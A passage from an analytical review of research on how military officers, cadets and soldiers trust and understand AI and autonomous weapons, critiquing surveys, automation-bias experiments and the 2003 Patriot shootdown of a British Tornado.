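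The officers wanted the technology to be regulated, but they seem to have cared little who regulated it. Their average trust was 0.67 under international regulation and 0.66 under American regulation, a difference that could easily be chance. Lushenko nevertheless emphasises international regulation, and some officers did write that they wanted an outside check on whether the US was following international law.

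He presents these results as evidence about strategic decisions, such as those leaders make in a crisis, and suggests that researchers who doubt the link could add scenarios explicitly about strategy. But the experiment is probably better evidence about weapons than the paper's title implies, because the officers rated a technology that army forces use for strikes, reconnaissance and similar tasks, and his earlier articles described the experiment as a study of AI on the battlefield.

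The officers had a much easier task than a real commander because each description gave the number of civilian casualties and the contribution to the mission, which a commander has to predict before launching a weapon. An officer who trusts an autonomous weapon after reading that it harmed no more than two civilians may not know how to tell whether the next one will do the same.

### Supporting a weapon without trusting it

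Lushenko ran a separate experiment at the same colleges that month, described in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023). He varied whether the AI made tactical or strategic decisions, and whether a human or a machine oversaw them. Each officer read one of the four resulting scenarios or a baseline that mentioned neither feature, then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it.

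Trust fell most, by 18.8 percent from the baseline, when the AI made strategic decisions under machine oversight. It fell by 10.5 percent when humans oversaw those decisions. Support for machine-run strategy also fell by about 18 percent. At the tactical level, however, support for machine control was about 6.5 percent higher than in the baseline group, and officers supported it significantly more than they trusted it.

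Lushenko thinks officers may feel obliged to embrace kinds of warfare that go against their own preferences. In the Army War College podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, with Sparrow and Henschke, he said that senior officers had absorbed military leaders' message that the technology would be "game-changing". This could be right, but the ratings don't show the officers' reasons.

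Lushenko defines trust as the belief that a technology will reliably perform as expected. A more ordinary explanation is that an officer can doubt that a weapon will do so and still want it, because the alternative is slower or puts more soldiers in danger. Under either explanation, an officer who supports buying an autonomous weapon does not necessarily expect it to behave as planned.

It is also unclear how far the officers were thinking of weapons. Lushenko uses "minotaur warfare" to mean that machines direct humans at the tactical level. The term would cover a computer that sent a patrol to a hilltop but never fired at anything, and it need not cover a drone that chooses its own targets, since such a drone may not give orders to anyone.

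### Cadets in the United States and Australia

*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and the philosopher Rob Sparrow, examined the common assumption that younger officers will trust military AI more because they grew up with computers. On the podcast, Lushenko said their research showed that cadets could be *trained* to trust machine control on the battlefield about as much as they already trusted AI used for strategic decisions. He concluded that cadets may be as much "digital immigrants" as digital natives. In his 2026 article, he cites the cadet study as consistent with his finding that service members don't want to hand decisions over to machines completely.

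In November 2023 Lushenko extended his nine-feature experiment to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. He reported for the Modern War Institute that they trusted the technology more than the senior war college officers did. They were also more willing to work with systems that misidentify more targets, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. Lushenko says this was not misplaced optimism, which would mean the cadets knowingly accepted more mistakes in return for success. The cadets differed from the officers in age, training and experience, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered.

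The Australian survey was larger and asked a more concrete question. In early 2019 researchers surveyed more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all of them aged 18 to 24. Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report how willing they were to deploy on a combat mission in a team with robots. The robots had four levels of independence:

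- When a human operator controlled every function, 3.3 percent of the cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling.
- When the robot could perform some preprogrammed functions by itself, still under human control, this rose to 6 percent.
- When the robot made preprogrammed decisions about using force in predefined areas, only 51.7 percent were willing or somewhat willing, and many more cadets than before were unsure.
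- When the robot could apply force independently, 13.2 percent were fully willing.

Galliott and Wyatt conclude that "a significant majority" of cadets would be unwilling to deploy alongside fully autonomous lethal weapons, but their figures don't support this. For the most independent robot, 41.9 percent of navy cadets, 48.2 percent of army cadets and 50 percent of air force cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling, or roughly 47 percent overall. These cadets form a majority only if those who were unsure are added. Elsewhere, Galliott and Wyatt also count unsure army cadets among those who "expressed discomfort".

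They also treat the third robot as semi-autonomous. Under the US definition it would probably be autonomous, because it decides when to use force, even though people set its rules and boundaries beforehand. On that reading, a slim majority of the cadets were willing to serve alongside an autonomous weapon, provided that it had a delegation limit. Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka also analysed the Australian data in *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*. They argued that cadets are open to working with autonomous systems "under the right conditions", which fits the numbers better.

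The cadets cared most about whether the weapons would work accurately and safely. More than 86 percent rated accurate targeting and identification as an important concern, and 83 percent said the same of safety. Loss of human control was important to 75.5 percent, but only 59.4 percent rated accountability as important, although it is central to Horowitz's defence of American policy.

### British and Finnish officers

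Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025) held nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving military personnel about ethical principles for human augmentation, which means using science or technology to push a person's physical or mental performance beyond normal limits. Lushenko's 2026 article cites their British study, *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, as evidence that his findings may hold in other countries. He says it shows senior British officers weighing much the same factors when they consider AI in tactical, operational and strategic decisions, but the study was about augmentation, which is a different subject.

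The study is not evidence about how British officers understand autonomous weapons. Some of the principles, such as transparency, accountability and respect for international law, would also suit a policy on those weapons, but an officer who agrees that they matter for enhancing soldiers' bodies hasn't shown how he or she would apply them to a drone.

A Finnish survey is more relevant, though it covers AI and cyberwarfare more than weapons. For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 students on Finland's general staff officer course between 2023 and 2025. The students were officers with roughly ten to fifteen years of service, and 69 percent of those invited took part. One statement in the survey was that advanced AI could independently run "precisely defined and limited military operations", including giving orders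 to soldiers. Many replied that humans must keep responsibility for decisions affecting people's lives. Some would let AI give orders to autonomous systems but not to people.

Turunen and Keinonen summarise their results as strong support for using AI in demanding tasks if a human stays *on* the loop. Yet many respondents wrote that humans should have the last word, which sounds more like a human *in* the loop. Many respondents also found it hard to draw boundaries because the survey's phrase "strictly limited" was ambiguous.

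Another statement was that the military should limit AI to routine data collection and monitoring. In autumn 2025 the answers shifted markedly, and most favoured using AI as widely as possible. Respondents argued that restrictions would only give the enemy an advantage. The shift may reflect a change of mind among Finnish officers, or just a difference between student groups.

### The limits soldiers asked for

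The people who would work beside these weapons are often more junior than the officers in these studies. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 130 soldiers, most of them American, by researchers at a US Army armaments centre in New Jersey. The soldiers answered between December 2023 and September 2024, some after field exercises and others online. There were four questionnaires. In the most relevant one, 88 people gave written advice to engineers developing fully autonomous lethal weapons. Another drew 140 responses about battlefield robots in general, and the other two, with 22 and 10 respondents, asked how confident an AI would have to be before a soldier acted on its output.

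Some of the soldiers would never use a fully autonomous lethal weapon, others would accept one only if a human gave permission or pulled the trigger, and some would let AI identify, target and attack. They were generally more comfortable with AI for detection and surveillance. They wanted commanders and operators to be able to control the weapon throughout an attack, and especially to have an emergency stop to prevent harm to civilians or friendly troops.

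The soldiers asked for more than Directive 3000.09 requires, although Mezzacappa and colleagues say the soldiers' wishes are in line with it. The directive requires a way to stop an attack only in operator-supervised weapons, so a soldier who believes that every approved autonomous weapon has a working emergency stop could be mistaken.

In their written answers, the soldiers also wanted the weapon to tell friend from foe at least 90 percent of the time. Some demanded 100 percent accuracy in identifying civilians and friendly forces, which neither a weapon nor a human gunner can guarantee. But when respondents were asked how much confidence an AI would need to report before they acted, their average answer was 70 to 80 percent.

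The accuracy figures measure how often the system is right, while the confidence figures are the software's estimate of how likely it is to be right in a particular case. If those estimates are sound, a soldier who acts on reports of 75 percent confidence will be wrong about a quarter of the time. That error rate may be acceptable for deciding where to point a camera, but 75 percent is well below the accuracy that soldiers wanted in an attack. The groups were small, so the mismatch proves little about soldiers in general, but it suggests that a military should explain what a confidence score means before asking soldiers to set limits with one.

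### Agreement on oversight, disagreement about what it means

In both the American officer experiments and the Australian survey, support or trust tends to be lower when machines can use lethal force more independently. Civilians respond similarly. In a nine-country survey of 9,000 people reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use of military AI in every country. The main exception is that senior American officers were more supportive of machine control at the tactical level, though they did not trust it more.

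Respondents who want human oversight mean different things by it, such as a final human decision before each attack, an emergency stop or a regulator outside the military. Of these, only the decision before each attack would rule out autonomous operation. An engineer would therefore need to know which kind of oversight officers want before deciding what to build.

Rank seems to matter in the United States, where the cadets trusted AI more than the war college officers did. Machine-run strategy was also less popular than machine-run tactics. In Australia, 14 percent of army cadets were unwilling to deploy with a robot that made preprogrammed decisions about force, compared with 7.8 percent of navy cadets. Galliott and Wyatt doubt that service culture alone explains the difference, because the cadets had trained mostly alongside the other services. They think army cadets may have had complicated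 land battles in mind when they rated safety and accuracy.

Comparisons between countries are much less reliable. Lushenko asked Americans about trust, Galliott and Wyatt asked Australians whether they would deploy alongside robots, and Turunen and Keinonen asked Finns whether they agreed with general statements. An officer could distrust a robot and still deploy alongside it if ordered to. These questions differ too much to show whether Americans are more cautious than Australians or Finns.

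### Trust and knowledge

None of the surveys shows whether respondents could say when a weapon would select and attack a target by itself. Lushenko defines trust partly in terms of a technology performing "as expected", but he did not ask the officers what they expected. Two officers could each rate a drone 4 out of 5, one because they think it needs human approval before it fires and the other because they think it doesn't. Their scores would be the same even though at least one of them was wrong about the drone.

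Lushenko notes that some scholars call this kind of trust "calibrated". His officers' trust did rise with the performance they read about, from 0.59 at moderate precision to 0.70 at maximum precision. But the weapon was imaginary, so there was no actual performance to check their trust against. On the podcast with Lushenko, Adam Henschke, another philosopher, made a related distinction between whether people trust a technology and whether it deserves their trust. Sparrow warned that being used to a technology is not the same as understanding it.

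A few questions came closer to testing knowledge. Virtually all the officers in Lushenko's conjoint experiment identified China and Russia as adversaries, and France and Israel as allies or partners. Apart from an attention check, this is the only item he reports that had something like a right answer, and it wasn't about how weapons work. In his other experiment, more educated officers trusted military AI less. Lushenko infers from this that knowledge raises doubts, but a higher degree is a poor measure of what an officer knows about a particular weapon.

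In the Australian survey, a small minority of cadets were unwilling or unsure about deploying with certain robots. Galliott and Wyatt point out that the descriptions of these robots could apply to equipment already in Australian service, and think it unlikely that these cadets would refuse to serve in a unit that had remotely controlled gun turrets or the Phalanx. They recommend training to dispel "remaining myths". Nobody asked the cadets whether they knew their military used such equipment. They may not have known, but a cadet could also know about the Phalanx and still dislike the thought of working beside a "robot".

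In a companion paper on design, Galliott and Wyatt asked cadets how much it mattered to understand how a system works. They also asked about ways to see who had authorised a robot's actions, what it planned to do, how confident it was, and whether it had understood an instruction. Cadets cared more about reliable, transparent decision-making and being able to monitor the system than about ease of use. Their answers are useful for designing a control screen, but do not show whether a cadet looking at that screen would correctly predict the robot's next action.

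The American soldiers asked for a lot of information, which is some indirect evidence that they felt they lacked it. They wanted to know how a weapon distinguishes friend from foe, how often it had succeeded and failed in similar missions, and at what ranges it was safe and effective. Those who make decisions about using the weapon particularly wanted to try it in difficult conditions, and valued reports from other soldiers who had.

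A survey could test respondents' knowledge with a simple question about whether a real drone, permitted to attack tanks inside a marked area, would follow a tank that drove out. Engineers could check the answer against the drone's software. The survey could also ask whether Directive 3000.09 requires a person to approve every shot. Samotin (2026) came closer to this kind of test by examining whether 236 West Point cadets relied too much or too little on a machine's recommendations, but the study concerned decision-support software rather than weapons.

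### Who answered, and when

Lushenko calls his war college respondents a convenience sample and says they do not represent the US military. He collected nine ratings from each officer, which gave him more than 800 observations and made his estimates more precise, but the sample was still only about a hundred officers at two colleges. His two experiments took place at the same colleges in the same month, so they are not independent evidence about officers elsewhere. The Australian survey was much larger but covered one academy, and most of its respondents had not yet held a command. The US Army researchers could collect little information about their respondents. The Finnish survey had a high response rate and is probably the most representative of the group it studied, but that group was one course in a small military.

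Almost all respondents were also judging a machine they had never used. Lushenko admits that some of his random combinations may seem unrealistic, and that a questionnaire cannot reproduce the sleeplessness and anxiety of a crisis. Mezzacappa and colleagues say they should have separated semi-autonomous from fully autonomous weapons more clearly and written simpler questions. They want future surveys to ask about specific weapons after soldiers have handled them or at least watched a demonstration, to rely less on "abstract theoretical speculations".

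All of these surveys predate the 2026 American war with Iran, and the Australian answers also predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Jungherr and colleagues cite reports that AI helped the US quickly strike an unprecedented number of Iranian targets, and reports of civilian casualties. An officer who took part in that war may now trust such systems more or less than the war college students did in October 2023. Finnish officers' answers on restricting AI shifted within two years while Finland was at peace, so the American figures could well be out of date.

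## Experiments on how people judge the software's part

The surveys recorded how people felt about weapons they had mostly only read about. Experiments can better show what people think the software does. A researcher can change one fact about a weapon and see whether people describe it differently, or set a task with right and wrong answers and count how often people give up a right answer because software disagrees. Few experiments of either kind have used military participants. The most relevant come from the Dutch defence ministry and from West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

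### What Dutch defence staff read into a drone attack

Verdiesen (2017), in *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*, tested whether people who work for the Dutch military regard an autonomous weapon as a tool like any other. She did the research for a master's degree while on a Dutch army posting to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About 40 military colleagues passed her questionnaire on, and she received 239 usable responses, 149 from military staff and 90 from civilian employees of the defence ministry.

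Everyone read a story about a supply convoy near Mosul, in Iraq, with an armed drone overhead. A vehicle approaches the convoy at high speed, carrying four people with large weapon-shaped objects. The driver is a known insurgent. The drone attacks and kills all four, and also five children who were playing near the road. Each respondent read one of three versions:

- **Human-operated:** a person controls the drone remotely, detects the vehicle and identifies the driver.
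- **Plain autonomous:** the drone detects the vehicle, identifies the driver and attacks.
- **Deliberating:** the same as the plain autonomous version, except that the drone compares several possible responses by itself, considering what speaks for and against each, before it chooses to attack.

Respondents then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with four statements about the drone: that it thinks independently about what to do, deliberating between options; that it independently decides whether its goal should be to eliminate the vehicle; that it has various options and independently decides whether it needs to eliminate the vehicle; and that it independently decides whether to launch a plan of selecting the vehicle as a target, calibrating its weapons and attacking. Verdiesen averaged the four ratings into an agency score, which is reasonable because people who agreed with one statement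 tended to agree with the others.

Verdiesen had registered in advance her hypothesis that military staff would see the plain autonomous drone as no more of an agent than the human-operated one, and as clearly less of an agent than the deliberating one. Instead, respondents gave the plain autonomous drone a higher agency score than the human-operated drone (p = 0.001, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap). The difference between the plain autonomous and deliberating drones narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). She rejected her hypothesis and concluded that defence staff see these weapons as more than just tools.

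The survey software should have divided people equally among the three groups, but only 64 completed the human-operated version, against 96 for the plain autonomous one. Verdiesen suspected that either the software was faulty or some people had expected a survey about autonomous weapons and quit when they got one about a remotely controlled weapon. If people did quit for that reason, the groups may have differed in more than the story they read. She also pooled military and civilian staff because the 149 military respondents were too few to split into three groups, so the main result is about the ministry's staff as a whole rather than soldiers alone.

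### Is it wrong to say that the drone decides?

The Dutch staff mostly seem to have interpreted the word "autonomous" reasonably. Before the story, both autonomous-drone groups read that such a drone "will select and engage targets without further human intervention", which is close to the US definition. Anyone who then agreed that the drone independently decides whether to select and attack the vehicle was repeating what they had just read. In the human-operated version, a person made those choices, so a lower score was also correct. The result that contradicted Verdiesen's hypothesis is roughly what one would expect from attentive readers, and it suggests that the staff noticed who was picking the target.

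The statement about thinking and deliberating is more doubtful, because the plain autonomous story doesn't mention deliberation. The drone's software might compare several options or apply a simple rule that a fast vehicle driven by a known insurgent is a target. A respondent who strongly agreed that the plain autonomous drone deliberates was guessing at how it works. Many may have guessed this, since explicitly describing the deliberation raised the scores only a little.

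That guess could matter a lot to a commander. Software that weighs pros and cons might hold fire when its camera picks up children by the road, while software that only matches vehicles to a target description would not. But the experiment is weak evidence that people make this mistake, because a p-value of 0.063 doesn't show that respondents saw no difference between the two drones, and military staff credited the deliberating drone with noticeably more agency than their civilian colleagues did.

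Verdiesen's four statements are a poor test of her hypothesis, which was about whether staff see "mental states" in the weapon. People say that a thermostat decides when to turn on the heating without believing that it has a mind. An early pilot included a fifth statement, that the drone consults the commander's moral rules and decides whether the attack is morally appropriate. Agreement with that would have been better evidence that someone credited the software with too much, but she dropped the statement after the pilot.

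Some specialists would object to saying that machines decide independently. Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum (2019), in *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quote NATO guidance that advises against defining autonomous systems at all, because machines "cannot be autonomous in a literal sense". Schraagen (2024) argues that systems have only "bounded autonomy", much as people have only bounded rationality. The drone in the story has bounded autonomy, since its engineers and commander set the terms on which it attacks. But within those terms the drone alone picks the vehicle, so the Dutch respondents were not wrong to say so. Schraagen thinks that bounded autonomy makes meaningful human control possible. If he is right, a commander most needs to know what the bounds are, and Verdiesen's statements did not cover them.

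### Deciding without taking the blame

The 2019 article by Verdiesen and colleagues gives the same Dutch respondents' answers to other questions. On the 0 to 100 scale, their trust that the drone would act correctly in future averaged 41 for the human-operated drone and 30 for the autonomous ones. They thought the human-operated drone's actions showed more respect for human dignity (36, against 24 to 28 for the autonomous ones). The autonomous drones' actions also worried them more, averaging 67 for the plain version and 72 for the deliberating one, against 53 for the human-operated drone. The gaps are more informative than the averages themselves, because the same nine people die in every version and any drone that has just killed five children is likely to get a low score for trust.

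Respondents also rated the statement that "the drone is to blame for the action". Surprisingly, the Dutch staff blamed the human-operated drone slightly more (23) than the autonomous ones (15 and 18). Some may have taken "the drone" to include its pilot, since a remotely controlled aircraft seems the least likely culprit. They thought the autonomous drone did more of the deciding, but they did not blame it more. This position is coherent and resembles Horowitz's view that software can select a target while a person stays responsible for the attack. Verdiesen's pilot studies also included a question about blaming the commander, but the final questionnaire did not, so the Dutch answers don't show whom the staff held responsible.

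In a second study, 294 civilians recruited online answered differently. They rated the autonomous drones about 50 for blame and the human-operated one 29, but trusted all three about equally. Verdiesen and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups directly, because neither is representative. The difference still fits the idea that people who work in a military are used to separating who carries out an attack from who answers for it.

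*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* summarises an earlier experiment with broadly similar results. Participants read about a strike that would stop a terrorist attack but endanger a child. They blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed an autonomous drone or an AI about equally for either choice. Perhaps they saw the pilot, but not the software, as part of a chain of command that wanted the strike.

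### West Point cadets and an unreliable adviser

The Dutch respondents judged an attack that was already over. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) instead gave people a task and then offered them advice, some of it wrong, to measure both automation bias (relying too much on a machine) and algorithm aversion (relying too little on one).

Of the 529 West Point cadets invited in May 2025 from a compulsory international relations course, 236 completed the experiment for a tiny amount of course credit. They had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds, five easier and five harder. In the hardest pictures, one of the three features was completely hidden, so nobody could be sure of the answer.

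In most rounds the cadets then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. Three things varied at random:

- The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst.
- The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still undergoing it.
- The advice was either right or wrong.

One round in nine, on average, came with no advice and no chance to change the answer.

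For comparison, Kahn and colleagues used an identical experiment that Horowitz and Kahn had run in 2022 on 9,000 adults in nine countries, namely the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. *Bending the automation bias curve*, which Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024, reported a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own competence. People who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, while those who knew more tended to judge better. However, only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both questions about AI correctly, so the sample included few real experts. From it, Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 people who were 25 or younger and, like the cadets, had attended university.

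### Counting the trials

The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the matched civilians in 9.0 percent. These figures cover only the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture. They understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because the totals seem to include trials in which the advice was right.

A calculation supports this. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each should have produced about 524 trials with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9). Kahn and colleagues report 516. For the 702 civilians the same sum gives 1,560, and they report 1,592. The totals therefore appear to be all the easier trials with AI advice. If the advice was wrong in about half of them, as random assignment implies, the rates roughly double:

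| | Cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Times people switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Trials with wrong advice, if half (calculated) | about 258 | about 796 |
| Share of trials with wrong advice (calculated) | about 8% | about 18% |
| Kahn and colleagues' adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |

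Kahn and colleagues estimated the adjusted rates with a statistical model that used only trials with wrong AI advice and accounted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The adjusted rates closely match the calculation and are the better figures to quote. On either count, the cadets made this mistake less than half as often as the civilians. The cadets' rate is imprecise because it rests on only 20 mistakes. The model's 95 percent confidence interval for the cadets runs from 4.4 to 12.1 percent and does not overlap with the civilians' interval of 15.0 to 21.3 percent.

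The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues report aversion in 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the civilians', and conclude that people were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. But they count people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. A cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer after receiving correct advice would seem to count as averse to algorithms.

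Judging by the numbers, this seems to be what happened. The 44.4 percent is 229 trials. If the AI was right in about 258 trials, counting all 229 as refusals would mean the cadets rejected good advice nearly nine times out of ten. That is hard to believe of people who got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, because they would already have agreed with the AI in most of those 258 trials. If they did about as well in the easier rounds as in practice, some 200 of the 229 cases were agreement, leaving only a few dozen real refusals. This is a rough calculation from published totals, and the cadets may have done worse under time pressure than in practice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's own answer, but they don't discuss people who agreed with the advice from the start.

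Two of their conclusions look unreliable because they depend on the aversion figures. One is that aversion was much more common than automation bias, and the other is that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did nothing to make them accept good advice. The finding that cadets were misled by wrong advice less often does not depend on those figures.

### Better judgment or more confidence

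Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' advantage, though they say they can't prove it. Their own model gives this explanation little support, because once it controlled for attendance at West Point, neither people's knowledge and experience of AI nor their attitude to it predicted whether they followed wrong advice.

A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. The civilians got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, when guessing between the two possible answers would score 50 percent, even though those rounds had no time limit and nothing was hidden. A cadet who is usually right has more reason to keep their own answer when an adviser disagrees than somebody who is guessing. The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the civilians overall, and a person who never changes an answer cannot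 show automation bias in this experiment. However, practice scores did not predict automation bias in the model, and the gap between cadets and civilians remained after adjusting for those scores.

The groups also differed in nationality and in when they took part, and only the West Point students had gone through its selection process. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three years between the surveys don't matter much, because identifying an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology. They are right about the task, but people's willingness to trust an AI's answer could easily have changed between 2022 and 2025.

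The cadets' general trust in AI was almost the same as the civilians' (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the cadets followed wrong advice much less often. Most of the surveys of officers and soldiers measured attitudes, but an officer's trust score may be a poor guide to what that officer does when the software is wrong.

The AI label made little difference. Cadets changed their answers 6.5 percent of the time after advice from an AI and 6.1 percent after advice from a human analyst, a gap small enough to be chance. Elsewhere Kahn and colleagues report that cadets switched answers 14 percent of the time overall, so these lower figures probably cover only some of the trials. If people defer to a human analyst as readily as to a machine, "automation bias" may be the wrong name for much of what the experiment measured. Commanders would then need the same safeguards against confident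 advice from staff officers as from software.

The cadets did respond to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They switched 8.5 percent of the time when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was not, while the civilians' rates barely differed. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibrated trust. The cadets' response was reasonable given what they had read, but the experiment assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the untested one. The cadets were relying on a description of the testing. Commanders will often have to do the same with a new weapon, and how well they judge it will depend on how accurate the description is.

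### When the advice is about values

Many decisions about an attack have no right answer, unlike identifying an aircraft in a picture. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied how advice affects such decisions. For three months, 62 American cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The assistant was a talking robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. Each cadet then chose among five options in an imaginary war, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers and saving all the civilians to the reverse.

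The cadets first chose without advice. The assistant then recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing the civilians, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The rate was almost the same whether the assistant was a robot (49 percent) or a person (48 percent). Next the assistant recommended the opposite, protecting the civilians even though more soldiers would die, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Just over half of the 30 returned to their original choice.

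This experiment suggests that an assistant, human or robotic, can shift what a future officer is willing to accept, at least for a few minutes. It does not measure automation bias, because its participants could not be wrong in the way the West Point cadets could. It also had no group that answered the question three times without advice, so some of the shift may reflect second thoughts or a feeling that the researchers expected a change.

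*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino et al., 2025) also studied cadets, who played drone operators on a battlefield and had to decide whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of harm to others. It examined whether the "moral behavior" of an AI changed the cadets' decisions and their sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of an action and its results. Other researchers cite the study in support of the view that relying on AI can weaken a person's sense of responsibility.

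This is a different kind of agency from the one Verdiesen measured. She asked how much of the deciding people attribute to the drone, while Salatino and colleagues were interested in how much of it operators felt was their own. An operator could know that he or she had approved a strike and still feel that the machine had done it. That would be a problem for the American policy, which relies on commanders and operators to exercise judgment, even if all of them could describe the weapon accurately.

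### Advice compared with delegated action

In the West Point experiment, cadets made the decisions with advice from software, whereas the operator of an autonomous weapon supervises software that decides. A cadet who did nothing after hearing the AI's advice kept his or her own answer, but an operator who does nothing while a Phalanx is in automatic mode lets the software's choice stand. The same reluctance to change course would therefore make the cadet look independent of the software and the operator look compliant with it. For this reason, the cadets' low rate of automation bias can't be generalized to people supervising a weapon, whose characteristic mistake would be failing to step in. Psychologists call this an error of omission, and Kahn and colleagues say their design could not measure it.

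The adviser in their experiment was also wrong about half the time, which no military would tolerate in a weapon. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A crew that has watched a weapon perform well for months could be much more trusting than a cadet who spent 12 minutes with an unfamiliar adviser. The opposite error, rejecting correct information from a computer, can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

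Commanders must predict when a weapon will fire, but no participant in these experiments had to. Verdiesen's respondents rated the drone after learning that it had attacked. The West Point cadets saw the adviser's answer before they settled on their own. If Verdiesen had stopped her story as the vehicle came into view and asked what the drone would do next, her respondents' task would have been closer to a commander's. But the drone was imaginary, so there was no software to check their answers against.

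## Investigations of air defence accidents

Accidents with air defence weapons involve real software and real crews, which the experiments lacked, and sometimes there is a recording of what both did. When a crew shoots down a friendly or civilian aircraft, investigators can compare what people thought was happening with what the computers recorded. These investigations take place only after something has gone badly wrong, so the reports show how crews come to misunderstand a weapon but not how often this happens.

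### Patriot's two modes

The Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of working on the system as an Army psychologist. He explains that in semi-automatic mode the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Automatic mode seems to make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under the US definition.

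Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where targets are much easier to misidentify. Early studies by Hawley and his colleagues suggested that the software was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it could not handle unusual or ambiguous cases reliably. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

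That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because shooting down a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for people to do step by step. In Hawley's view, the Army left the war far too confident in the automatic mode. He warned about this in a 1992 paper, but it had no effect.

### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They checked it with IFF ("identification friend or foe"), equipment that sends a coded signal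 which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, but received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The software had classified the Tornado by its flight path and its lack of response to identification signals. Its criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and a Tornado starting its descent fit them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to fire early and trust the system, without focusing on how to recognise false alarms.

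The Patriot crew could not have known why the Tornado sent no identification friend or foe (IFF) reply, and could not tell a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder from an enemy missile. The Tornado's transponder had most likely lost power, a fault that might not show up in the cockpit. The Patriot battery had also not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used.

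It is unclear whether a person or the software started the launch. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, but its summary does not give the operating mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot operations in the war "largely automatic", and Hawley also implies that the units were using automatic mode. The crew may therefore have pressed a button or let the software's decision stand. They believed the symbol either way, but an autonomous weapon would have selected the wrong target only in the second case.

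The British board listed "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, but it was referring to the battery's limited links to other units. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and no full picture of the airspace. The Tornado's faulty transponder was one of the board's eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot battery. American officials put more weight on the transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and their investigators concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures.

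### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted another check before Patriot fired at any target. According to Hawley, units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The software could still select a target, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

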